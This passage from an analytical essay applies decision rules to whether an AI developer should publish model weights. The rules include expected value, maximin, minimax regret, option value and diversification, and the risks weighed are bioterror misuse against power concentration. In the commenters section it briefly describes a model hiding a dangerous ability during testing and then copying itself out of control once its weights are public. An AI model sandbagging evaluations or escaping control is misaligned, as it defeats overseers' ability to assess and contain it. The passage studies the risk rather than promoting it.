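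His practical advice is also more cautious than his total suggests. He describes publication as "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit, and won't campaign for it. He also thinks people worried mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against it. He would regard a company that published such a model as acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial body such as an informed citizens' assembly had made the decision. The formula doesn't account for who decides, so an expected loss of 100,000 lives counts the same whether a citizens' assembly or a chief executive accepts it.

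The calculation gives a much clearer answer about precautions. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data before training might cut the risk from open models by a factor of two or three. OpenAI's disappointing results with filtering suggest that even halving the risk isn't guaranteed, but on his figures it would be worth $50 billion to $500 billion a year. He thinks strict checks on DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability.

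The 100,000 deaths a year come from having any such model public, so a single release adds only the deaths that occur before a comparable model would have come out anyway. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. If dangerous knowledge of biology follows the general score, publishing the weights of Fable 5.1 on its first day would have caused about 17,500 deaths.

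### What commenters disputed

The most damaging objection to Greenblatt's post concerns the benefit to safety research. One commenter looked for safety work that used DeepSeek's largest open models and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Small models will become able to help terrorists later than large ones, and filtering their training data loses developers fewer sales, since customers who want a strong model will buy the large one anyway. A company could therefore keep most of the research benefit by publishing its small models and only hosting its large ones.

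Greenblatt replied that he was quite uncertain and saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. But he pointed out that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come close to the frontier, and he expected them to use larger ones over time. His concession is significant because research is one of only two benefits that could outweigh the deaths, and the other, public awareness, is even harder to measure.

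Another commenter recalled that the security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for "movie plot" ideas about how terrorists could do enormous damage cheaply. Readers sent in plenty, and terrorists haven't used them, which suggests that very few people are trying to kill as many others as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for the low probabilities he had in mind. That seems right, since a few decades without such an attack are only weak evidence against so small a risk. A third commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

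Some commenters argued that publication could make the later risks worse. North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch, but it might be able to retrain a published one. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during its developer's tests, then copy itself out of anyone's control once the weights were public. If such outcomes are likely enough, the term that Greenblatt counts in favour of release counts against it instead.

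One sceptic observed that AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings, profit from the idea that open models are dangerous, and compared that idea to past government attempts to restrict encryption. This financial interest is a good reason to check companies' estimates carefully, but it doesn't change how many people an epidemic would kill.

### Have open models reached the point where the view reverses?

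Greenblatt said in 2025 that open weights would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. For AI research, he suggested a threshold of perhaps 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms. He was less sure about models that could speed up the development of new bioweapons, but thought publishing their weights would probably be bad too.

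The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining this question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is above Greenblatt's threshold. But the estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is below the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check which estimate is closer, because METR's *Independent Assessment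 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted.

These results are for closed models, some of them unreleased, at a company with excellent researchers and many chips, but open models are not far behind. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which went on sale in early September, while METR was still doing its study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

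Kimi's general score could still overstate its usefulness in research, because open models lag further on some skills than on others. Raschka found that Kimi was 64 days behind at its release, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind in cyberattacks, for example. The best open models have probably come close to Greenblatt's research threshold and may have passed it, so his 2025 conclusion only weakly supports publishing a frontier model now. He also guessed that companies and governments would probably stop publishing by this point, but at least one developer hasn't.

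### One chance in 80,000

Suppose we count the later catastrophe as the death of everyone alive, or eight billion deaths. To make up for 100,000 deaths a year, each year of having open weights would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 100,000 divided by eight billion. That is 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000, which would bring a 30% risk down to 29.99875%.

The break-even point depends on how bad a dictatorship is compared with everyone's death. Someone who considers dictatorship less bad will need a larger reduction in its probability to justify the added misuse risk from releasing the model.

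| The later catastrophe is as bad as | Yearly reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 100 million deaths | 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) |
| 1 billion deaths | 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.00125 percentage points (1 in 80,000) |

The tiny effect in the last row would cancel the expected loss if open weights help by that much, but double it if they do equal harm, so the row alone doesn't show that open weights are worth it.

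A one-in-80,000 chance is large enough to care about. It is roughly half the chance that a person in Britain will die on the roads in a given year, and people wear seat belts to reduce that risk. The problem is that, while there are decades of crash records to show that seat belts work, there are no comparable records of how publishing a model affects the chance of a takeover or a permanent dictatorship. Greenblatt and his commenters disagree about whether it raises or lowers that chance.

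Suppose an analyst thinks a year of open weights would cause 100,000 deaths and also change the chance of an eight-billion-death catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, but isn't sure in which direction. To minimize expected deaths, the developer should publish only if the analyst is more than 56% confident that the change is a reduction. Halving the yearly deaths to 50,000 lowers that threshold only to 53%. With 100,000 deaths and a change of 0.1 points, the threshold is 50.6%. The decision therefore depends much less on the estimate of yearly deaths, which has at least some evidence behind it, than on a slight hunch about the direction of an effect that nobody has measured.

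### Three options, three possible worlds

An invented example shows how the probabilities and the exchange rate interact. A developer has a strong new model and can publish its weights, offer it as a public service with safeguards, or give it to selected partners only. The developer doesn't know which of three worlds it is in. In the first, the model helps attackers much more than defenders. In the second, exclusive access to a model this strong lets whoever has it become dominant. In the third, neither is true.

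| Loss in points | Attackers are favoured | Exclusive access yields dominance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Safeguarded public service | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Partners only | 10 | 120 | 15 |

A point could stand for a million deaths or anything equally bad. Where attackers have the advantage, open weights are the worst option. The public service still loses 40 points because some attackers will get past its safeguards, and even the partners might leak something. Where exclusive access leads to dominance, sharing with partners loses 120 points. The public service loses 40, since customers get a good model but the developer keeps the weights and the version without refusals. The losses in the last column are missed benefits, such as research that people would have done with the model.

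The developer multiplies each loss by the probability of the world in which it occurs, then adds the results across the row. If the probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%, the service has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5. Three sets of probabilities, listed in the same order as the columns, lead to three different choices.

| Probabilities | Open weights | Public service | Partners only | Best option |
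|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 11 | 12 | 25 | Open weights |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 21 | 15.5 | 24.5 | Public service |
| 40%, 5%, 55% | 40.5 | 20.75 | 18.25 | Partners only |

None of these probabilities is absurd for a model whose effects nobody has seen yet. If the chance that exclusive access yields dominance stays at 10%, publishing the weights is best when the chance that attackers are favoured is below about 11.5%. The service is best from there to 42.5%, and sharing with partners only is best above that. A developer can therefore choose the service with some confidence without knowing whether the chance that attackers are favoured is 15% or 40%, but it can't tell whether to publish the weights if that chance could be either 10% or 15%.

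The dominance column already includes a value judgment, that dominance in the partners-only case is 1.2 times as bad as a wave of attacks with open weights. People who care more about freedom can multiply the whole column by a factor *w*. At probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, the expected loss is then 20 + *w* points for open weights and 11.5 + 4*w* points for the service. The two are equal when *w* is about 2.8, and open weights are the better choice when *w* is higher.

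A weight of 2.8 isn't extreme. It means treating a dictatorship as equivalent to 280 million deaths rather than 100 million, and the decision whether to count future generations can change the weight by much more than that. The weight matters less for some probabilities than for others. At 40%, 5% and 55%, the developer should share with partners if the weight is below about 1.6, offer the service if it is between 1.6 and 14, and publish only if it is above 14. So two people whose values for freedom differ by a factor of five might still both reject publication.

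At probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, even a developer that gives dominance zero weight shouldn't restrict the model to partners. Restricting access gives up so many ordinary benefits that the partners-only option has an expected loss of 12.5 points, compared with 11.5 for the service.

The developer can also use the table to work out the value of better evidence. If it could find out which world it was in before choosing, it would lose 10 points where attackers are favoured, 10 where exclusive access yields dominance, and nothing otherwise. At the same probabilities, its expected loss would be 3, compared with 15.5 if it chose the service without knowing. Perfect information would therefore reduce the expected loss by 12.5 points, and the developer should be willing to delay for it if the delay added less than that to the expected loss. Real tests reveal much less, but a laboratory trial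 that lowered the chance that attackers are favoured from 20% to 5% would change the decision.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Losses that will almost certainly never happen can dominate an expected-value calculation. Suppose someone thinks humanity's future could contain ten million billion lives, and that a permanent dictatorship would destroy the value of all of them. A one-in-100-billion chance of preventing that dictatorship then counts as much as preventing 100,000 deaths. Nobody can distinguish such a probability from zero. An opponent can reply that an engineered pandemic also has some tiny chance of ending humanity, which would destroy the same future. The 100,000 deaths then drop out of the calculation, and the decision depends on the difference between two guessed probabilities.

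The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think we shouldn't give probabilities for events such as nuclear annihilation or a catastrophic pandemic, because doing so misleads people, and that we can only tell stories about them. Phillips-Robins (2022) quotes them and disagrees in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a proposal for how US government agencies should assess catastrophic risks. If someone says that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the subway to work, they have treated the risk as negligible. A regulator also has to make a choice, even if it chooses to do nothing.

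The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which calls for aggressive action against extreme threats even if their probability is unknown. Phillips-Robins rejects it as theoretically unjustified and indeterminate in practice. Release decisions illustrate the indeterminacy, because people can invoke the principle both against publishing a model, citing pandemics, and against withholding it, citing dictatorship.

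The subway argument shows that people act as if they had probabilities, but those probabilities may be inaccurate. Phillips-Robins accepts that analysts shouldn't rely on the numbers alone when a result depends on low probabilities of enormous losses, and wants agencies to give a rigorous explanation in words as well. Similarly, an AI developer that justifies publishing a model's weights by a one-in-80,000 reduction in the risk of dictatorship has no reason to believe that number unless it can say who might have seized power, which of the model's abilities they would have used, and how outsiders with the weights would have stopped them.

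If a developer ignores every probability below some cut-off, its answer depends on how it divides up its decisions, although the method is simpler. Suppose it ignores anything below one in 100,000 and makes 100 releases that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. It will ignore all of them, even though together they carry a risk of about one in 10,000, which it would have taken seriously as a single decision. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, but he recommends that agencies not dismiss a risk just because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

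### When one disaster leads to the other

The formula adds the expected losses from misuse and power concentration. The sum is valid even if the two are dependent, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. The danger is that analysts will estimate each probability as though the other disaster couldn't happen.

Suppose publishing a model adds a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths. If such an attack would make a permanent dictatorship ten percentage points more likely, publication also adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If a permanent dictatorship is counted as equivalent to 100 million deaths, that added risk is equivalent to another 100,000 expected deaths, ten times the number from the attack itself. A misuse specialist working alone would leave out this political loss.

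One reason to expect such a link is Leicht's argument that visible disasters lead governments to take control of AI. Another comes from a commenter on Greenblatt's post, who suggested that COVID seems to have made societies worse at thinking and quicker to react, so a surge in bioterrorism could damage their judgment when they need it to manage advanced AI.

When both disasters happen, the total loss may also differ from the sum of the two separate losses. In the three-option example, attackers being favoured and exclusive access yielding dominance never occur together. Suppose instead that, in the first set of probabilities (10%, 10% and 80%), each still has a 10% chance but there is a 5% chance of both. If the losses in the overlap are the sum of the two columns, the expected loss is still 11 points for open weights and is 12.25 for the service. But under open weights, an attack might give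 somebody an excuse to seize control for good. If that raises the loss in the overlap from 110 to 150, the expected loss for open weights rises to 13, and the service becomes the better choice.

Concentrated power could also reduce the risk of misuse, since a ruler who watches everyone might catch attackers that a free society would miss. Analysts can include all of these effects in the calculation, but they then need more numbers, such as the chance that a government would respond to an attack by seizing control and never giving it back. These numbers are among the hardest to estimate.

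### Small risks over many releases

Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer who judges each release by its marginal risk may approve a long series of small increases that add up to a large one. If 50 releases each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%.

This doesn't by itself refute the expected-value rule, because benefits accumulate along with risks. If each release is worth a 1% risk, 50 of them may be worth a 39% risk. But this holds only if each calculation includes the harm that the release causes, and when there are several developers, their calculations can miss all of it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and 100,000 people a year will die if at least one of the models is public. Each company expects the other two to publish, so it correctly calculates that its own release will add no deaths. All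 three publish, and 100,000 people a year die.

Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, on the grounds that total risk hardly changes. The study gives several reasons why total risk might rise. A company can't easily evaluate a competitor's model or be sure that its safeguards really are weaker. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them. One careless developer could also lead many others to lower their safeguards at the same time.

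The estimate of how much risk a model adds depends heavily on what the developer compares it with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, each new model may appear to add little risk even if the whole series has added a lot. The paper also reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they are inconsistent in stating which baseline they use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes comparisons that are based on "a moving target" and made without outside oversight.

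The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep" and regards the choice between the two baselines as unresolved.

Developers could report both baselines, because the two inform different decisions. A company deciding alone whether to publish needs to know what its own release would change, given what others will do, while a government deciding whether to restrict all such releases needs to know their combined effect. In the case of the three companies, each release adds no deaths given the other two, but together they cause 100,000 deaths a year, which only the government, or the companies acting jointly, can reduce.

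The risk from withholding models can add up in the same way. If a company keeps ten models to itself in succession, and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, no single decision looks important, but together they add 0.1 percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship is counted as equal to 100 million deaths, that increase is as bad as 100,000 deaths.

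## Maximin and other rules that do without probabilities

An expected loss depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, and for power concentration these are mostly guesses. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from ordinary risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes them as situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster: a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. A developer's estimate of the probability that publishing a model will prevent a dictatorship wouldn't be much more useful.

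According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), people are unsure both what effects frontier models will have and how likely those effects are. Rules that don't use probabilities help only with the uncertainty about likelihood. A developer using one still has to list the possible states of the world and the losses in each.

One such rule, the principle of insufficient reason, treats every world on the list as equally likely. In the three-option example, the public service has the lowest average loss, at about 28 points, compared with 37 for open weights and 48 for partners only. But Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the developer divides up the worlds. If the developer lists four kinds of attack as four separate worlds, each with the losses from the column where attackers are favoured, partners only has the lowest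 average loss, at 29 points against 34 for the service, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

Maximin avoids this problem because it ignores how many worlds there are. The developer finds each option's worst outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which you either receive $100 or get shot if you choose A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist if you choose B. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly choose B, although A could be the better choice if the chance of being shot were known to be tiny.

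### When should the worst case decide?

John Rawls, who made maximin famous in political philosophy, considered it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. On Sunstein's account, Rawls thought it made most sense when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has little or no idea of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
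- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner used the same conditions to build a precautionary principle for public policy, and added that the threats must be realistic.

The condition about probabilities fits power concentration better than misuse. Forecasts of an epidemic vary enormously but within rough limits, a situation Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Limits can be enough to settle a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can go ahead without knowing more. A release decision is harder, because nobody knows whether withholding a model raises the risk of dictatorship a lot, a little or not at all. Still, a developer that treats both dangers as completely unknown ignores what trials and forecasts have shown about misuse.

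Both threats probably meet Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons, and people attempt coups fairly often. However, deciding what is realistic still takes a rough judgment of probability because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know at least that it is very unlikely.

Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes also holds, since few people would call a pandemic with millions of deaths or a permanent dictatorship acceptable. But publishing the weights and restricting them to partners each have a catastrophic worst case, so the developer can't eliminate the risk of catastrophe by choosing one over the other.

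This makes the remaining condition, caring little about what one gives up, by far the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees because higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. He also points out that the condition can make maximin trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify paying $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

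Withholding a model means giving up much more than that. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power among the benefits of open weights. A developer might reasonably give up some research and some customers to avoid an epidemic. But it makes little sense to say that a developer cares very little about the spread of power, since that may prevent the other catastrophe, power concentration.

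In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule generally a "terrible idea" for regulation but lists four situations in which it is attractive. Some of these fit a release decision better than others.

| Sunstein's situation | Does a release decision fit? |
|---|---|
| The worst case is very bad and not improbable | Doubtful for either danger from a single release |
| The worst case is very improbable, but so bad that its expected loss may justify eliminating it | Possibly for both, depending on the exchange rate |
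| Extreme outcomes are more probable than usual ("fat tails") | Plausibly for both, since the worst epidemics and permanent dictatorships dominate the averages |
| Nobody can assign probabilities | Largely for power concentration, only partly for misuse |

Maximin adds nothing to the expected-value rule when the expected loss already justifies eliminating the worst case. It matters only when the risk has fat tails or no probabilities can be assigned. Even then, Sunstein warns against using it if removing the danger would impose very large burdens or give up large gains, including "miracles", meaning small or unknown chances of enormous benefits. A model that might help cure a major disease would be a natural example.

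Sunstein also describes the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. He thinks it can be reasonable when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has a far better upside. Someone who considers an epidemic and a dictatorship about equally bad, and who expects open weights to bring much larger ordinary benefits, could use this to argue for publication. The argument is weaker when the developer can also offer a hosted service whose worst case is milder than either.

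### The worst losses in the three-option example

In the table of losses, the worst outcome is 100 points for open weights, 40 for the safeguarded public service and 120 for partners only. Under maximin, the developer therefore chooses the service, whatever the probabilities are. But this choice depends on how bad the developer considers dominance to be compared with attacks.

| Losses from dominance | Worst loss: open weights | Worst loss: public service | Worst loss: partners only | Maximin picks |
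|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 100 | 40 | 120 | Public service |
| Divided by ten | 100 | 40 | 15 | Partners only |
| Multiplied by five | 100 | 200 | 600 | Open weights |

The service wins as long as the weight on dominance is between one third and 2.5. If the original table treats a dictatorship as equivalent to 100 million deaths, the range is 33 million to 250 million deaths. With probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, the expected-value rule switched from the service to open weights at a weight of 2.8. So in that example, whether the developer trusts its probabilities hardly affects how much weight dominance needs before publication is best.

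Maximin removes the need for probabilities but not for a common scale. In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) reached the same conclusion about precaution in general, which requires people to compare outcomes well enough to say which is worst.

The scale can be quite rough, though. Maximin uses only the order of the losses, so in this example it favors the hosted service if the developer accepts two comparisons. The first is that the dominance that might arise with a hosted service is less bad than the attacks that might follow open weights. The second is that the dominance that might arise with partners-only access is worse than the attacks that get past the service's safeguards. Someone who refuses to say how many deaths would be as bad as a dictatorship may still be able to make both comparisons.

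The choice of which worlds to include matters as much as the scale. If the developer dismisses dominance as far-fetched and deletes that column, the worst losses are 100, 40 and 15, and maximin selects partners only. If it instead deletes the column where attackers are favoured, the worst losses are 10, 40 and 120, and maximin selects open weights. Lowering a world's probability from 1% to zero usually makes little difference under the expected-value rule, but it can reverse the decision under maximin. Hansson finds it difficult to draw a principled line between scenarios that should count and those that are too remote, which is a problem for maximin because its result depends heavily on which scenarios are included.

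Economists have long complained that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Suppose the developer learns that there is a 0.1% chance that attackers are favoured and a 0.1% chance that exclusive access yields dominance, and that otherwise neither is true. Maximin still picks the service, although its expected loss is about 5 points, compared with about 0.1 for open weights. Sunstein replies that the complaint doesn't apply when there really are no probabilities, because nobody can then say that the chooser is overreacting to a small one. He accepts that it can apply when the probabilities have known limits, however, and for misuse they do. If a laboratory trial and several surveys all suggested that a model added almost no risk of an epidemic, it would be strange to ignore that evidence when choosing.

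### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin in 1951 for considering only the worst worlds, and suggested judging each option by how far it falls short of the best one available. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the reasoning. For each world, the chooser finds the option that would do best there. An option's regret in that world is the difference between its result and the best result:

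Regret = the option's loss in a world − the smallest loss any option has in that world

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the three-option example, the smallest possible loss is 10 points if attackers are favoured, 10 if exclusive access leads to dominance, and zero otherwise.

| Regret in points | Attackers are favoured | Exclusive access yields dominance | Neither | Largest regret |
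|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Safeguarded public service | 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Partners only | 0 | 110 | 15 | 110 |

The service wins again. It isn't the best choice in any of the three worlds, but it never scores more than 30 points below the best choice.

Dominitz and Manski write mainly about missing data, and they doubt that today's machine learning is on course to handle it better than people do. In one of their examples, nobody can observe both what happens when a patient gets a treatment and what would have happened to the same patient without it. The same problem arises with releasing a model, because nobody can observe both the world where the developer released it and the world where it didn't. More data of the same kind can't fill such a gap, so analysts have to rely on assumptions. Dominitz and Manski think it is often more honest to consider several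 possible worlds than to assume enough to leave only one.

They recommend first discarding any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse, which rules out none of the three options here. Among the options that remain, they see no uniquely correct way to choose. They find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far from the best choice one can end up, but decision theory doesn't rank it above maximin or expected value. They put more emphasis on making a realistic list of possible worlds. Listing too few means claiming certainty that the evidence doesn't support, and listing too many means ignoring what people credibly know.

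Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when some harm would happen anyway. Suppose we add a fourth world in which a rival publishes an equally dangerous model whatever the developer does, and the loss is 130 points with open weights, 131 with the service and 135 with partners only. The small differences are missed benefits. This world is now the worst for every option, so maximin switches to open weights because of a one-point difference. The largest regrets are still 90, 30 and 110, so minimax regret still selects the service. Minimax regret therefore fits the idea of marginal risk much better.

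Calculating regret means subtracting one loss from another, so the developer has to know how much worse one outcome is, not only which is worse. The choice also depends about as much as before on the weight given to dominance. The service has the smallest maximum regret when that weight is between 0.27 and 3, while partners only has the smallest below that range and open weights has the smallest above it.

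Minimax regret also has the strange weakness that an option nobody would choose can change which of the others wins. Suppose the developer in the original example considers publishing its training data and code along with the weights. This would lose 200 points where attackers are favoured. In the dominance world, it would gain 60 points by breaking up other companies' power as well, and in the remaining world it would make no difference. Its largest regret is 190 points, which makes it the worst option on the list. But the service now falls 100 points short of the best result in the dominance world, whereas open weights never falls more than 90 short, so open weights wins. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing any estimates.

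Even so, the rule has had serious uses in research on climate policy, which resembles a release decision because cutting emissions too little and cutting them too much are both expensive mistakes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that several dozen groups run climate models and that nobody has a reliable way to identify the best one. He and two colleagues used minimax regret to compare policies, treating each credible model as possibly correct.

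Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applied the rule to a regulator that must set the share of an AI company's computing power that goes to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works. In the cases Gan tested, fixing the share in advance did only slightly worse than choosing it with that knowledge, unless the safety work also made the models more capable. This is encouraging for rules of this kind, but Gan could describe the possible technologies in a formal model, and nobody has a comparable model of how a release affects the distribution of power.

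### Paying to keep options open

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses only once. In practice it can often wait, learn more and choose again, but once it has published the weights, it can't recall them. James Zhang concludes that because publication can't be undone, everything a developer does beforehand is more important.

Sunstein developed two principles for such cases in his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. His principle for catastrophic harm is that regulators should take very large losses seriously even when they are unlikely, and perhaps pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid them. It doesn't help much here, because both dangers are catastrophic. His principle for irreversible harm looks more useful. It is that people who are unsure about a harm they couldn't undo should be willing to pay something to keep their options open while they learn, much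 as an investor pays a small fee now for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

This seems to favour withholding. Suppose the developer limits the model to partners for six months while it runs a trial that will show whether attackers have the advantage. If they do, it keeps the restriction. Otherwise it publishes the weights. Ignoring the benefits lost during the delay, the worst loss from this plan is 10 points, compared with 40 for the service.

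But the plan relies on publication after six months to undo whatever power the partners have gained. If six months of exclusive access is long enough for someone to become permanently dominant, the plan's worst loss is 120 points, and the service is again the maximin choice.

Deciding how much benefit to give up in order to wait requires probabilities again. With the same 20%, 10% and 70% as before, publishing immediately has an expected loss of 21 points. Waiting for the trial has an expected loss of 3 points if power gained in the meantime is reversible, so the developer should give up at most 18 points of benefits to wait. If that power is permanent, waiting has an expected loss of 14 points, and the developer should give up at most 7. In that case, someone who gives dominance more than about 1.6 times its original weight should prefer to publish immediately. Sunstein notices a similar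 difficulty for government agencies. Ideally they would compare the costs and benefits of delay, but they lack the information to do so, which is also why they want to delay.

The available evidence suggests that a single six-month delay is usually much easier to reverse than publication, because open models catch up within months and economic dominance would take years to achieve. The exceptions would be a model that greatly accelerates AI research or one that can break into military systems, because a short lead in either area might be enough to secure a longer one. For such models, the developer can't assume waiting is the cautious choice.

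Delaying every general release is harder to defend than delaying one. If a company gives every new model to the same partners six months before anyone else, those partners stay six months ahead permanently, even though each delay ends on time. Hansson's warning that local caution can add up to a lack of caution overall applies here. Changing the partners, or including groups that have reasons to watch one another, would reduce the problem.

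A hosted service keeps more options open than its modest performance in the table suggests. The developer can publish the weights later if dominance becomes the greater worry, or restrict access if attackers turn out to have the advantage. Neither move would undo attacks that had already happened, and competitors could train on the service's answers in the meantime. However, of the three options, only the hosted service lets the developer respond to bad news about either danger without first exposing the world to the worst version of the other.

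### Does precaution forbid every option?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) ends its case for a tiered approach to open weights by saying that a model nobody can release safely must not be released at all. Someone who worries about dictatorship could apply the same caution to withholding and say that a model nobody can withhold safely must not be withheld. Hansson argues that precaution has to apply symmetrically. But a developer who accepted both statements might have no permissible option left.

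Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for regulating any possible risk, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that these versions forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Lengthy testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

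Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Since COVID, almost everyone can picture a pandemic, but a company slowly acquiring power that no court can check is much harder to picture. A developer that follows its sense of caution will therefore probably guard mainly against misuse.

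Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle avoids paralysis by applying only when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. That works for many policies, but it gives a developer no guidance on whether to release a model, because one of the conditions is that caution sacrifices little, and withholding the model sacrifices more than that. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does. For example, a captain who slows down in fog is careful without comparing worst cases. The AI equivalent might be to widen access gradually and keep checking for trouble.

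A more practical defence of precaution is that it corrects for institutions' neglect of some risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the idea's appeal to cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. Sunstein grants that precaution sometimes leads to good results in this way, but answers that officials may also be neglecting the risks on the other side. For AI releases, his reply arguably supports more attention to power concentration, for which developers have no test like the ones they use for weapons.

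Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers the most developed reply for AI. He defends only a weak form of precaution, in which regulators weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. They should block it when a mistaken ban would do little harm by comparison, allow it when a mistaken ban would do great harm, and in between let it operate under observation. His example of the middle course is the regulatory sandbox, which allows a limited trial for a set time. He argues that the strong versions conflict because their supporters refuse to trade the values behind them against anything else.

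This avoids Sunstein's charge, but only by accepting that precaution can't replace weighing the two dangers. Kaivanto's middle course also depends on evidence that can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. In his model, if the evidence can't distinguish them at all, there is no reason to wait and observe, and the decision depends entirely on which mistake has the higher expected loss. A limited trial of a new model could reveal a good deal about jailbreaks and attempted attacks, but almost nothing about the danger of power concentration unless somebody also recorded who was gaining power from the model and whether anyone could still stop them.

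## Portfolios: spreading releases, safeguards and moral assumptions

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing one option from a list. Investors usually spread their money across several options instead. Someone who puts $100 into one company with a 10% chance of going bankrupt has a 10% chance of losing it all. Someone who puts $10 into each of ten such companies has the same expected loss, $10, but if the bankruptcies are independent, the chance of losing everything is one in ten billion.

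This is diversification, and it works when the investor can divide the money and the losses don't all happen together. They often do, because a recession hurts nearly every company. The economist Harry Markowitz warned in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) that returns on securities are "too intercorrelated" for diversification to remove all the risk.

Diversification is attractive for release decisions because it doesn't need good forecasts. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) cites research in which investors who split their money evenly did better than those who used limited data to estimate how each asset would perform. There is even less data for estimating power concentration.

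### One open release is enough

A tenth of a model's weights would be useless, and restricting the full weights to a tenth of the world would work only until somebody shared a copy. Spreading the decision over many developers doesn't help much either, because the misuse loss from several release decisions is close to the largest individual loss, rather than the average as in a financial portfolio. If ten developers have models that could help someone build a virus and only one publishes, an attacker can download that model and get the full capability.

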